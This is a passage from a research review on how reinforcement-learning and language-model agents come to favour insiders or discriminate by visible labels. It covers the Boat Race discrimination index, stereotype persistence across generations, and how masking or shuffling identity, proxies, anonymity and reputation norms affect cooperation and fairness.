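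After a billion steps of training, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues froze the learner and tested it for 600 episodes in a new community where colour and behaviour were unrelated. A learner with a memory could still adapt within an episode by watching who paddled in the first race, remembering their badges, and looking for them in the second.

### The discrimination index

To see what a learner was choosing by, the researchers recorded the share of its races spent with each type of partner: purple cooperators (pc), purple defectors (pd), teal cooperators (tc) and teal defectors (td). The discrimination index combines the four shares:

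D = |P(pc) − P(pd)| + |P(tc) − P(td)| − |P(pc) − P(tc)| − |P(pd) − P(td)|

The first two terms measure how strongly the choice depends on conduct, and the last two how strongly it depends on colour. Suppose a learner in the test community always rows with purple partners, half of whom cooperate. Its shares are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so its index is −1. A learner that rows only with cooperators, equally often of each colour, scores +1, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

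A learner can also score 0 while segregating completely. If it rows only with purple cooperators, it is choosing by conduct and by colour to the same degree, so the two terms cancel out. Yet it never accepts a teal partner, however well that partner rows. A learner with a positive score can still favour one colour. One that spends 70% of its races with purple cooperators and 30% with teal ones scores 0.6, although it rows with teal cooperators less than half as often as with purple ones. The index measures whether conduct or colour matters more to the learner. For the agents the learner passes over, the relevant comparison is between cooperators of the two colours, P(pc) against P(tc).

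A learner that made the best use of its information would have a negative score in the first race, when colour is its only guide, and a positive one by the eighth. The trained learners' scores were mostly still negative in the last race, and the more closely colour had tracked conduct in training, the more negative they were. Learners without memory, which could not recall a badge from one race to the next, did worst, but memory improved the scores only slightly.

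The learners had therefore carried a preference from a biased community into one where it was useless, and applied it to partners they had never met. Chen notes that earlier studies of labelled language-model agents in repeated interaction had not tested whether a bias transfers to new members of a labelled group. Boat Race tests this for agents that learn from rewards. But because the researchers stopped training the learners before moving them, the result only shows that the preference persists when the partners change. Further training in the unbiased community might have gradually removed it, as continued experience did in the foraging game.

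The learners' reliance on colour grew roughly in proportion to its correlation with cooperation, which was also surprising. In theory, a learner with no other information should choose purple every time as soon as it can detect that purple partners cooperate even slightly more often than teal ones. If 60% of purple bots and 40% of teal bots cooperate, always choosing purple finds a cooperator in 60% of races, while choosing purple in only 60% of races finds one in 52%. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that learners may hedge because five bots are drawn at random for each episode, which makes colour a less dependable guide in some episodes than in others. This is fairly good news for designers, because even a partial reduction in the correlation brought a partial improvement. If learners had relied fully on any detectable correlation, reducing it would have had no effect until it was almost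 gone.

### What relying on colour costs

Paying attention to conduct would have earned the learners more. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues provide a simple model that makes it possible to work out how much. Let γ(i) be the probability that a learner has a cooperative partner in race i, counting from 0. Its stickiness, s, is the probability that it manages to stay with a partner that cooperated. Its awareness, ω, is the probability that it picks out a cooperator when it needs a new partner. The probability of a cooperator in the next race is then:

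γ(i+1) = 1 − (1 − sγ(i)) (1 − ω) (1 − γ(0))

The learner ends up with a defector only if it fails to stay with a good partner, fails to spot another one, and is then unlucky when it chooses by colour.

Suppose a learner paddles in all eight races, earning 3 points with a cooperator and 0 with a defector, and half of each colour cooperates, so γ(0) is 0.5. If the learner chooses by colour in every race, s and ω are both 0, and it can expect 8 × 0.5 × 3 = 12 points. If it leaves every defector and stays with the first cooperator it finds, s is 1, and its chance of having a good partner rises from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on, for an expected total of about 21. If it also watches the other boats during the first race, it can choose a known cooperator from the second race onwards and expect 1.5 + 7 × 3 = 22.5. A learner that knew who cooperates from the start would earn 24.

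The same calculations give different results in a biased training community. The right-hand column below assumes that 90% of purple bots cooperate and that the learner prefers purple. Both columns assume that the learner's preferred partner is always available.

| How the learner chooses | Points when colour predicts nothing | Points when 90% of purple bots cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| By colour in every race | 12 | 21.6 |
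| Stays with a cooperator, leaves a defector | 21.0 | 23.7 |
| Watches every boat in the first race | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Knows everyone's conduct in advance | 24 | 24 |

A learner that watches how everyone behaves gains 10.5 points over one that judges by colour in the unbiased community, but only 2.1 in the biased one. More generally, if a share p of the preferred colour cooperates, the gain is 21 × (1 − p), so it shrinks as colour becomes more reliable. The researchers tested the learners in the unbiased community after they had formed their habits in the biased one, where watching behaviour helped much less.

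Better rewards for the chooser don't guarantee that outsiders are included. In the second row of the table, a learner that starts with purple, leaves every defector and keeps the first cooperator it finds earns about 21 of the 24 points in the unbiased community. If it also draws every replacement from purple, it never rows with a teal partner, yet its index in the last race is about −0.01, which looks almost neutral. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues similarly find in their model that too much stickiness makes discrimination worse by locking in a biased first choice.

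### Why the learners did not switch

The trained learners didn't reliably stay with good partners. They rowed with the same partner in successive races about a third of the time, compared with a fifth if they had chosen at random. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to disqualified players leaving fewer partners to choose from. In the model, a learner that keeps a good partner one time in three and otherwise chooses by colour earns about 14 points in the unbiased community, barely more than one that uses colour alone.

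The learners were able to choose the partner they wanted. Those from communities where colour and conduct matched perfectly followed colour almost as consistently as possible in the tests. Purple and teal were visible at a glance, but choosing by conduct was much harder. A learner had to notice how players in other boats were rowing, connect this with a four-pixel badge, and remember the badge until the next race.

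The early preference also reinforced itself. Once a learner had found that purple partners were better on average, it mostly chose purple partners, and those encounters kept confirming the rule. Occasional encounters with teal partners usually went badly in the biased community, so random exploration pushed the learner back towards purple. To discover the better strategy, it would have had to accept those losses long enough to learn which individuals were worth choosing. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. I think this habit is harder to dislodge than the one in the foraging game because the learner was right about the average, whereas every encounter with the other colour in the foraging game was evidence against the habit.

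### Marking the cooperators

Because the difficulty was partly perceptual, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues tried making good conduct easier to see. In further training runs, they put a crown on any player that had paddled for at least 75% of its rowing in the race. In the weakest version, a perfect cooperator's crown vanished soon after the race ended, so the learner still had to remember who had worn one. In the strongest, it lasted until players chose their next partners.

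Longer-lasting crowns led to less discrimination and higher rewards. With the strongest version, the average index in the last race was positive for every training community except the one where colour matched conduct perfectly, so a crown added no information. Learners became much better at finding cooperators once the crowns lasted long enough, but weak crowns made little difference. First-race choices hardly changed, because nobody had earned a crown yet.

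Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that a designer could add such signals when deploying an agent, without retraining it. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that crowns keep a strong reliance on colour from taking hold when learners have them throughout training. A learner that already relied on colour and had never seen a crown would not have learned what one meant. It remains to be tested whether such a learner would learn to use crowns faster than it would give up colour.

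The crowns were also perfectly accurate, and the researchers warn that an unreliable signal, or one controlled by a malicious actor, could do harm. Even with an accurate signal, an outsider that nobody accepts would never have the chance to prove itself where places are scarce, because a player earns a crown only by rowing.

### When newcomers conform to the expectation

The bots in Boat Race rowed the same way whatever the learner expected of them. Partners that learn may instead change their behavior to fit the learner's expectation, so the learner never sees the evidence it needs to unlearn it. Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, built a trading game in which this happens. Agents chop wood or mine stone, and most are much better at one than the other. To sell, an agent must go through a market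 decider, a separate learner that sees the agent's identity code and predicts which resource it has brought. The sale goes through only if the prediction is right.

At first the 16-digit codes were random, and the decider had to learn what each agent was good at. Its predictions matched the agents' skills 95% of the time. Gelpí and colleagues then made three of the digits a group label. In a group known for chopping, for example, half the agents were skilled choppers and a quarter were skilled miners. The decider learned the group's reputation before it had learned about the individuals, and began to expect wood from everyone with that label. Miners in the group found that their stone often didn't sell, so they increasingly brought wood, although they were bad at collecting it, and this made the decider's expectation more accurate.

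The effect grew with population size. Among 30 agents, the decider predicted most minority members correctly from their own skills. Among 600, it judged them almost entirely by their group, since there were many more individuals to learn about but only a few labels. Minority members earned less than comparable agents had earned under random codes, and majority members earned more.

Gelpí and colleagues then removed the original basis for the stereotype by replacing a fifth of the agents at a time with newcomers whose skills were unrelated to their labels. The decider already expected wood from one group and stone from the other, so the newcomers earned more reward by complying. Stereotyped behaviour became stronger with each replacement, even as the real difference between the groups disappeared. The agents' total reward fell too, so the convention was now harming the population as a whole.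 The pattern was similar when 447 people played adapted versions of the two roles. After the last replacement, those playing the decider overestimated how common the supposed group skill was by about 19 percentage points.

Finally, the researchers replaced the decider with an untrained one. By then, no agent from the original population remained, and labels were as unrelated to skill as the random codes had been at the start. The new decider still learned the old stereotype, because the agents it met were already behaving according to it. The first decider, facing the same distribution of skills without that history, had learned to judge agents individually. The stereotype persisted because of the order of the replacements. At every stage, newcomers learned it from remaining agents that had already adapted to it.

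## Does masking or shuffling identity stop agents from favouring insiders?

If an agent favours some co-players because of a visible feature, a designer can try hiding that feature. Whether that works depends on which feature the designer hides, because a co-player's appearance can reveal both its group and its individual identity.

The most thorough way to mask identity is to make all agents look the same. Perolat and colleagues' agents did look the same, and although they still drove one another away from the apples, they had no visible marker they could use to favour one rival over another. A designer can also keep the colours but reassign them at random in every episode, so that agents can't use colour to recognise a co-player from one episode to the next.

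Other masks hide only the group or only the individual. If a designer removes the group colours but leaves names or badges, an agent that already knows its allies by name can still recognise them. If the designer removes names and badges but leaves the colours, an agent can tell red from blue but cannot tell one blue agent from another, so it has to judge each blue agent by what blue agents in general have done. In Boat Race, for example, a learner without badges would have had little except colour to guide its choice of partner.

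### Masking after training, shuffling during training

The timing of the mask matters as much as its form. Suppose a trained policy fires at 90% of blue newcomers, who are outsiders, and 10% of red ones, who are insiders. If the designer freezes the policy and then hides the colours, the network still needs a value for its colour input. If every newcomer appears red, the agent fires at 10% of them. If every newcomer appears blue, it fires at 90% of them, including insiders. If they all appear grey, a colour that was absent from training, its behaviour is hard to predict. Red and blue newcomers get the same treatment in all three cases, but outsiders are certain to be better off only in the first.

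None of these masks changes the policy. As soon as the designer restores the colours, the agent again fires at 90% of blue newcomers and 10% of red ones.

Shuffling during training affects what the agent learns in the first place. Suppose an agent gains 4 by excluding an outsider and loses 6 if it excludes an insider by mistake, perhaps because it loses a fellow guard. If outsiders are always blue, firing at blue newcomers earns 4 each time and firing at red ones costs 6, so the agent learns to treat the colours differently. Now suppose the designer reassigns colours at random in every episode, and half the newcomers are outsiders. Firing at a newcomer of either colour then brings an average of

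0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1

The agent learns to fire at neither colour. A few episodes may favour one colour by chance, but later episodes tend to cancel that out.

This reasoning assumes that no other agent responds to colour. If the others already follow the rule "fire at anyone whose colour differs from yours", then in any episode a red agent's red co-players are its allies and the blue ones are its rivals, even though the designer assigned the colours at random. An agent that can see its own colour may then do better by following the same rule. Shuffling prevents agents from learning that blue is bad, but it does not necessarily break a convention of favouring one's own colour.

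Such a convention would also be easy to miss, because different agents would be outsiders in each episode and every agent might earn the same average return over many episodes. To detect it, an experimenter would have to compare returns by colour within each episode and relate them to who held the orchard. One way to prevent the convention is to shuffle colours separately in each agent's view, so that a co-player looks red to one agent and blue to another and agents have no shared colours to coordinate on.

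Shuffling also does not change the payoffs. Excluding an outsider still earns 4, so an agent that cannot use colour has an incentive to find another way to recognise outsiders.

### When another cue gives the group away

Position could be one such cue. Suppose that insiders usually approach from inside the orchard and outsiders from outside it, so that position reveals a newcomer's group with 80% accuracy. If newcomers come from both groups equally often, an agent that excludes everyone who seems to be an outsider is right four times in five. Each exclusion brings an average of

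0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2

The mask halves the gain from excluding outsiders, from 4 to 2, but agents still benefit from exclusion unless accuracy falls to 60% or lower. At 60%, the expected gain (0.6 × 4) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 6).

The threshold changes if one group is more common than the other. The table shows the average gain from excluding a newcomer that seems to be an outsider, assuming the cue is equally accurate for both groups. Letting a newcomer in counts as zero.

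| Accuracy of the cue | 25% of newcomers are outsiders | 50% are outsiders | 75% are outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | −3.5 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| 60% | −2.7 | 0 | +2.2 |
| 80% | −0.3 | +2.0 | +3.2 |

A mask protects outsiders better when they are a small minority of newcomers than when they are a large majority. Exclusion benefits the agent only if more than 60% of the newcomers it excludes are outsiders. When a quarter of newcomers are outsiders, even a cue with 80% accuracy falls short of that threshold, because only about 57% of the newcomers it flags are outsiders. When three quarters are outsiders, exclusion benefits the agent without any cue, so it would fire at every newcomer even if the mask were perfect.

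Several weak cues can also combine to make exclusion profitable. Suppose position, speed and route each reveal a partner's group with only 55% accuracy, and their errors are independent. If the groups are equally common, exclusion based on any one cue is unprofitable. But when all three cues indicate an outsider, they are right about 65% of the time, and excluding that partner gains the agent about 0.5. An experimenter who tests the cues one at a time would wrongly conclude that the mask had removed the incentive to exclude.

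In algorithmic fairness, a proxy is a feature that stands in for a hidden one. A lender might delete ethnicity from its loan applications, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, but a statistical model may still infer much of the missing information from postcode, school and employer together. La Malfa and colleagues' game contains an obvious proxy, because agents with the sensitive attribute also move more slowly. Even if the designer hid the attribute, a co-player could infer it from their speed.

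Learning agents could also create their own proxies for identity. If insiders gain by recognising one another, training reinforces any distinctive habit that helps them do so, such as turning around twice before entering the orchard. Outsiders might learn to copy the habit to get in, and the insiders would then need a new one.

A designer can look for leaks by training a separate program to guess each co-player's group from the masked observations. If it guesses well, the agents could probably learn to do so too. A poor result is weaker evidence that nothing leaks, since another program might find a pattern this one missed.

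Leaked identity cues matter most while agents are still learning. A frozen policy that relied entirely on colour cannot start using position after the colours are masked. If training continues, however, the policy can learn to use position instead. The exclusion gap may then close when the mask is applied but slowly reopen, which a short test would miss.

### When all outsiders look the same

Hiding individual identities while leaving groups visible can create favouritism that was not there before. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (Montrey and Shultz, 2019) simulates a population in which this happens. The agents belong to arbitrary groups and are designed to find members of other groups harder to tell apart than members of their own, as humans tend to.

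In each run, 1,000 agents play a prisoner's dilemma with ten neighbours each. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3. Each agent estimates two probabilities for every neighbour: p, the chance that the neighbour cooperates when the agent cooperates, and q, the chance that it cooperates when the agent defects. The estimate of p is

p = (times both cooperated + 1) / (times the agent cooperated + 2)

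and q works the same way for the times the agent defected. With a benefit b and a cost c, the agent cooperates if

pb − c > qb

With b at 3 and c at 1, agents cooperate only if p exceeds q by more than 1/3. Both estimates start at 0.5, so every agent defects at first. Agents then learn that defection is met with defection, so q falls and they try cooperating.

When agents tracked every neighbour separately, cooperation settled at about 84%, with no difference between the two groups. The labels were visible throughout, so visible labels alone did not cause favouritism in this model.

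Montrey and Shultz then made agents keep a single pair of estimates for the whole other group. Cooperation within each group lasted, but cooperation between the groups rose quickly and then collapsed because agents retaliated against the wrong neighbours. Suppose an agent has five neighbours in the other group, two that cooperate with it and three that don't. Its shared p settles near 0.4. If q is 0.1, the agent cooperates only when p is above 0.43, so it defects against all five. The two cooperators did nothing to provoke this, and they count it against the agent's entire group. With separate estimates, the agent would have kept cooperating with those two.

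Dividing the population into more groups reduced the favouritism, since fewer of an agent's neighbours shared a label and one defection affected fewer of them. Raising the benefit of cooperation relative to its cost also reduced it. Having fewer neighbours helped when there were 20 groups, but with two groups, cooperation between them could not be sustained even when each agent had just three neighbours.

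Masking that removes names but leaves colours may therefore be worse than no masking. The risk is greatest when insiders can still recognise one another in some other way, for instance because they trained together, and only outsiders become hard to tell apart. If a mask made insiders equally hard to tell apart, cooperation within the group might suffer too, but the model does not include this case. Köster and colleagues found that agents can also learn to treat outsiders as alike. In their foraging game, agents with little experience of the other colour were worse at singling out its one slow member.

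In the model, an outsider loses only its neighbours' cooperation, and the agents don't fight over territory. But guards who cannot tell newcomers apart would face the same difficulty. After one newcomer strips a patch of apples, they could not keep that one out and admit the rest.

### Visible, hidden and false labels

The most direct tests of masking come from four 2026 studies of language-model agents. The models read a text description of their situation and choose an action. They do not learn from rewards during the experiment, although they can respond to what has happened so far.

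In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) divided 20 agents into two groups with invented names, Kappa and Tilon. On each turn, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and picked one of six actions, such as a compliment, cooperation, a neutral reply or criticism. Fixed rules then updated the agents' trust in each other, scored from 0 to 1. A compliment raised each agent's trust in the other by 0.15, and a neutral reply left it unchanged. Lee ran 500 turns with each of six small open-weight models, repeated every condition 20 times, and measured bias as an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other group.

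When agents could not see their partner's group, the average bias stayed within 0.008 of zero for all six models. When they could, it ranged from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3. In the main version, labels appeared up to 21 times per turn. Showing them only twice, once for the agent and once for its partner, still produced 34% to 80% of the effect.

When agents saw the labels, they gave more of their friendly actions to their own group but did not become more hostile, since neither criticism nor gossip increased. Qwen3 complimented insiders 14.6 percentage points more often than outsiders and cooperated with them 15.8 points more often, while outsiders got more neutral replies. Lee gives the overall range of these differences as 5 to 16 points in the abstract but 6 to 30 in the results, so their exact size is uncertain. The trust scores also depend on the simulation's rules. In a calibration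 without any language model, each percentage point of difference in compliments added about 0.012 to the trust gap after 500 turns.

For one model, Falcon, hiding the labels closed the gap between insiders and outsiders by raising trust in outsiders, while trust in insiders barely changed. Average trust was 0.671 with labels hidden. With labels visible, it was 0.670 for insiders and 0.624 for outsiders.

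Lee also tested a form of scarcity by letting each agent cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its turns. The bias did not increase in any model. However, the test only limited how often agents could be generous, and they could not keep anyone away from a resource.

Hiding labels had a similar effect in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, which mixed models from up to five families, such as Gemma and Qwen, in groups of 9, 12 or 25. In one game, the agents voted until at least three quarters of them backed the same leader. In the other, they voted to remove one another until only a few were left. The group succeeded or failed as a whole, so no agent gained by favouring its own family. In each round, every agent chose two others and sent them its vote and a message. The researchers recorded how often the recipients then voted the same way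 as the sender, and used those records to find clusters of agents that agreed. They then scored how closely the clusters matched the labels, from near 0 for no relationship to 1 for an exact match.

| What agents saw | Leader game | Removal game |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family labels | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False family labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

The clusters in the last row followed the false labels. They matched the models' true families much less closely, with scores between 0.03 and 0.29, and the highest scores came from small, uneven groups where the false labels partly overlapped with the true ones. Meaningless colour names also produced factions, with a score of 0.95 in one version of the removal game. Shuffling the labels therefore changed the agents' allies but did not stop them from forming factions, as with the "favour your own colour"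 convention described above.

The agents could also have used writing style as a proxy for identity. Models of the same family write slightly more alike, and this similarity was detectable even when labels were hidden. The factions mostly did not follow it, but these games did not reward agents for finding their own kind. In the orchard example, recognising outsiders by position is worth 2 per exclusion. Agents may still learn to use a proxy when they gain from it.

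The factions also fall short of exclusion. The score measures whose votes agents copied, not whom they voted to remove, and removed agents lost no reward.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, divided 64 GPT-4o mini agents into two arbitrary groups and measured favouritism by asking each agent to split points between two others. Each agent chose one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7 treated both recipients equally, and lower-numbered columns favoured the first recipient, which was the insider whenever the two came from different groups. The average choice was between 6.5 and 6.9 when both recipients belonged to the same group, but it dropped to 4.67, 4.17 or 2.84, depending on the table, when one was an insider and the other an outsider. The drop was largest in the table where favouring the insider took the fewest points from the outsider. In the table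 with an average of 4.17, column 4 gave the insider 15 points and the outsider 9, while column 7 gave each of them 12.

The allocators knew each recipient's group but nothing about its conduct, so they had little else to base their choices on. Those choices became more biased over the course of the experiment. The result indicates that a label can trigger favouritism, but Wang and colleagues always showed the groups, so they didn't test whether hiding them would help.

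### Hiding labels once groups have a history

When Lee hid the labels, they were hidden from the start, so the agents never built up a history of favouring their group. Chen's agents first played ten rounds with visible labels, and when the labels disappeared, familiar names were enough for them to keep favouring insiders. In these tests, an agent could keep points for itself or give them to an insider and an outsider, and favouritism is the insider's points minus the outsider's. When labels were hidden but names were familiar, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the insider 6.58 more points out of 10 than the outsider. When the same two candidates appeared under new aliases, the difference fell to 0.11. It also fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

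Replacing the names with new aliases but leaving the labels visible didn't work either. It made practically no difference in 11 of the 15 models and changed the result by at most 1.4 points in the other four. The agents could use either a name or a label to connect a candidate with the history they had seen, so a mask had to remove both.

The one benefit of hiding labels alone was that individual conduct counted for more. In one test, the insider had been stingy towards the agent and the outsider had been generous. With labels visible, GPT-4.1 still gave the insider slightly more (0.5 points). With labels hidden, it gave the outsider 1.6 points more. The four smallest models favoured the stingy insider even without labels, perhaps because they were worse at keeping track of individuals.

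Chen also found that much of the apparent effect of labels came from asking agents to share points they could not keep. For GPT-4.1 mini, a label with no history behind it produced 6.23 points of favouritism when the agent could not keep any points, but only 1.84 when it could. The additional effect of history rose from 0.42 to 3.77. Wang and colleagues' allocators could not keep points either, and agents in Lee's simulation gave up nothing when they gave a compliment. Both studies may therefore overstate the effect of a label when agents must give something up to be generous, as when letting someone into an orchard leaves them with fewer apples.

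Agents' favouritism depended more on what they had seen others do than on the label. When Chen gave them a scripted history in which everyone shared equally, favouritism fell to between 0 and 1.6 points. When the history showed their own group favouring the other one, the agents also favoured outsiders, by 0.8 to 9 points. Masking identity leaves such a history in place and only makes it harder for agents to apply it to a particular individual.

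### Habits that come from text

These results are weak evidence about agents that learn a game from scratch. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about groups, loyalty and rivalry, so it may favour a Kappa over a Tilon before either has done anything. An untrained agent in Harvest has no such associations, and it learns to attach meaning to a colour only through the rewards that follow.

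The difference is clearer when labels carry social meaning. *From Single to Societal* reports that language-model agents considered personas from historically advantaged groups, such as men and White people, less trustworthy, and that they conformed more to agents sharing their persona. A grid-world agent could not have learned the first bias from a colour, because it was not trained on text about men or White people.

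Habit and incentive also need different remedies. If a label sets off a habit, hiding the label may be enough, because the favouritism serves no particular goal. An agent that excludes outsiders to get more apples still has that incentive when the label is hidden, and further training will reward it for finding a proxy for the label. The language-model studies may therefore make masking look more effective than it would be against learned exclusion.

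In one of Lee's side experiments, the models' favouritism looked little like a search for advantage. Lee told the agents explicitly that their groups were competing and that sticking together could help them. Llama, Mistral and Gemma responded by complimenting almost everyone, and their bias shrank. Agents that had learned to exclude outsiders because it benefited them would have had no reason to become more generous to their rivals.

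The models may also be imitating human experiments they have read about, in which people favour arbitrary groups. Chen counters that a model reciting those experiments would not favour outsiders merely because it had watched its own group do so. This is a good argument against simple recitation, but the models could still have learned conformity from text.

The effect of a label alone also varies greatly between models. Lee's models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini is now an old model. In Chen's tests of newer models, a label without a history had almost no effect on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. After a scripted history of group favouritism, however, Astra favoured insiders by 5.6 points and Sonnet by 5.7, while Opus favoured them by only 0.8.

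### Taking the mask off

In Chen's alias experiment, masking blocked favouritism without removing it. Each decision was a separate call with no memory of earlier ones, so the model and its history were the same in every condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the candidates almost equally when both names and labels were hidden, but favoured the insider by 6.58 points when the names were restored.

A mask added to a trained and frozen game-playing policy would fail the same test, because the mask doesn't change the policy. While the mask is on, it would pass a marker-swap test, but only because there would be no markers to swap. The experimenter has to restore the markers before swapping them.

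Blocking identity information can still be useful if the designer permanently controls what agents see. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation* recommends this for groups of language models. A central program records which model is which, for purposes such as assigning tasks and tracing errors, but the agents never see that record. This works only if agents have no other useful cues to identity. It would also do little for newcomers at an orchard whose guards fire at everyone, so the designer should check what outsiders earn.

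Shuffling identity during training is more likely to change the policy. Agents that have never found colour useful should ignore it once it stops changing, and should then pass a marker-swap test. The closest evidence from reinforcement learning is Rachum and colleagues' experiment with unreliable identity numbers, but they did not then restore reliable numbers and continue training.

The real test would be to train agents with shuffled colours, then fix the colours so that all outsiders were blue, and measure how long the agents took to start excluding blue newcomers. It would be fairer to compare them with agents that had played the same game for just as long while everyone looked alike than with beginners, who would also have to learn how to harvest, aim and guard an entrance. Agents trained with shuffled colours would already have many of those skills and might need to learn only which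 colour to fire at, so they could start excluding newcomers sooner than beginners even if shuffling had given them some resistance.

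## What does anonymity cost in cooperation?

An agent that can tell its co-players apart can shut some of them out, but it can also help those that contribute and refuse those that don't. Suppose agents meet in pairs, and each decides whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. Half the agents are contributors, and half are free-riders that accept help but never give it. If contributors can recognise one another, they help only each other. A contributor then gains 3 points and gives up 1 in half its encounters, for an average of 1 point per encounter, while a free-rider gets nothing. If everyone looks alike and nobody's history is visible, contributors must help everyone or no one. If they help everyone, a contributor averages 0.5 points and a free-rider 1.5, so learning agents will gradually shift to free-riding.

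### Cleanup with and without identities

The most direct measurement of how much anonymity reduces cooperation comes from one set of experiments reported in two papers. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had both people and learned agents play Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reinterpreted the same data in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, and state that the methods and numerical results are unchanged.

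The 120 human participants played in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one, and half the groups started with each. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars showed how much each had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, each player saw all the others in lavender and could see only their own bar.

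The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition and tested them in groups of five. Besides the reward for apples, each agent had a reward for its reputation:

−α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. Since α was between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, cleaning less than average lowered an agent's reward about 15 times as much as cleaning more than average by the same amount. Each step of cleaning adds 1 to c, which otherwise shrinks by 3% per step. A burst of cleaning therefore loses half its weight after about 23 steps, so an agent has to keep cleaning to maintain its reputation. This reward term is never positive, so an agent can gain reward only by eating apples.

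| Average per group and episode | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Agents: total return | 604 | 339 |
| Agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 |
| Agents: turn-taking score | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| People: total return | 1,227 | 982 |
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |
| People: turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Anonymity reduced the total return by 44% for agents and 20% for people. People played longer episodes with faster-growing apples, so their totals are not comparable with the agents'. The 2025 paper's conclusion that anonymity "destroys" cooperation seems too strong for the human groups, which still earned four-fifths as much under anonymity. The order of the conditions did not significantly affect people's results, so a period of anonymity did not seem to prevent a group from cooperating afterwards.

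Both papers attribute much of the benefit of being identifiable to turn-taking. The turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river, and 1 if the other four players always go before anyone goes again. Random order would score about 0.59. The identifiable agents scored clearly above that, but the people scored close to it in both conditions. Among both agents and people, groups that took turns more earned more. In a statistical breakdown, turn-taking accounted for about 47% of the agents' gain and 29% of the people's, but this kind of analysis cannot prove that turn-taking caused the gain.

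Hughes and colleagues (2025) suggest that turn-taking emerged because it is easy to discover. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarcer unless someone else goes to the river, so the others can learn to treat its return as a signal to take its place. Dividing the river into territories is harder to discover, because five agents exploring at random will rarely stay in five separate areas. Turn-taking also works against exclusion, because it gives every agent some time in the orchard.

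### Identity or information?

These experiments do not show how much hiding identity alone would reduce cooperation. For people, the anonymous condition removed both the colours and the other players' contribution bars. For agents, the reputation reward depends only on the group's average, so it does not require knowing who cleaned.

The two papers also describe the agents' anonymous condition differently. According to McKee and colleagues, agents received no information about how much co-players more than nine squares away were cleaning. The 2025 paper describes the information as substantially noisy. Either way, the agents had a poorer estimate of how much the others were cleaning. A designer could hide every colour but report the true average amount of cleaning. This would leave the reputation reward intact, though agents might find it harder to take turns.

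The agents also did not learn to reward contributors or withhold help from free-riders. The researchers built a concern for reputation into the agents' rewards, then measured what happened when the information that concern relied on became unreliable. The 2021 paper presents the model as predicting when and where people cooperate, but the 2025 paper allows that something other than reputation might explain the human results. The later paper also argues that anonymity should not affect agents whose added rewards depend only on how earnings are distributed, because those rewards do not depend on who earned what. If so, a designer could combine masking with such rewards, but the experiment did not test this prediction.

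### Helping those in good standing

In indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have treated others well, even if the two have never met. This requires reputations and a social norm, which here means a rule for updating an agent's reputation after it helps or refuses someone. The four standard norms below all approve of helping a partner with a good reputation and disapprove of refusing one, but they differ in how they judge an agent's treatment of a partner with a bad reputation.

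| Norm | Helping a bad partner | Refusing a bad partner |
|---|---|---|
| Stern-Judging | Bad | Good |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good |
| Image Scoring | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Smit and Santos, at the University of Amsterdam, added groups to this model in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Systems of Indirect Reciprocity*, a 2023 workshop paper. They simulated 50 Q-learning agents, 90% of them in a majority group. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 8. Before deciding, a donor saw whether the recipient's reputation was good or bad and whether the two belonged to the same group. The agents learned to cooperate quickly under Stern-Judging and Simple Standing and more slowly under Shunning. They did not learn to cooperate under Image Scoring, which gives an agent a bad reputation for refusing to help anyone, even a free-rider.

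None of the four norms depends on group membership, yet under Shunning the majority learned to help good insiders sooner than good outsiders. A majority agent meets an outsider in about one encounter in ten, so it has fewer chances to learn the results of helping one. This resembles the familiarity effect in the foraging game.

In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. The majority had 45 agents and the minority had 5. Stern-Judging led to high cooperation and fairness. They also tried a mixed norm that used Stern-Judging within groups and Image Scoring between them. Agents could still learn fair cooperation under this norm, but often only the majority benefited.

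A high level of cooperation can conceal such an outcome. With these group sizes, about 81% of random encounters are between two majority agents. If agents helped each other only in those encounters, the population would still cooperate 81% of the time, but its fairness score would be zero. A rule that sounds fair can also produce very unequal results. If each group helps all its own members and no outsiders, a majority agent has 44 partners who will help it and a minority agent has only 4, so the minority agent earns one-eleventh as much.

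The workshop paper also tested a norm that was the same as Shunning except that it approved of helping outsiders with bad reputations. Majority agents learned to help whenever it would earn them a good reputation, but minority agents learned not to help anyone. This is probably because most of a minority agent's partners belonged to the majority and would help it whatever its reputation, so it had little to gain from a good one. If so, the unfairness would harm the majority.

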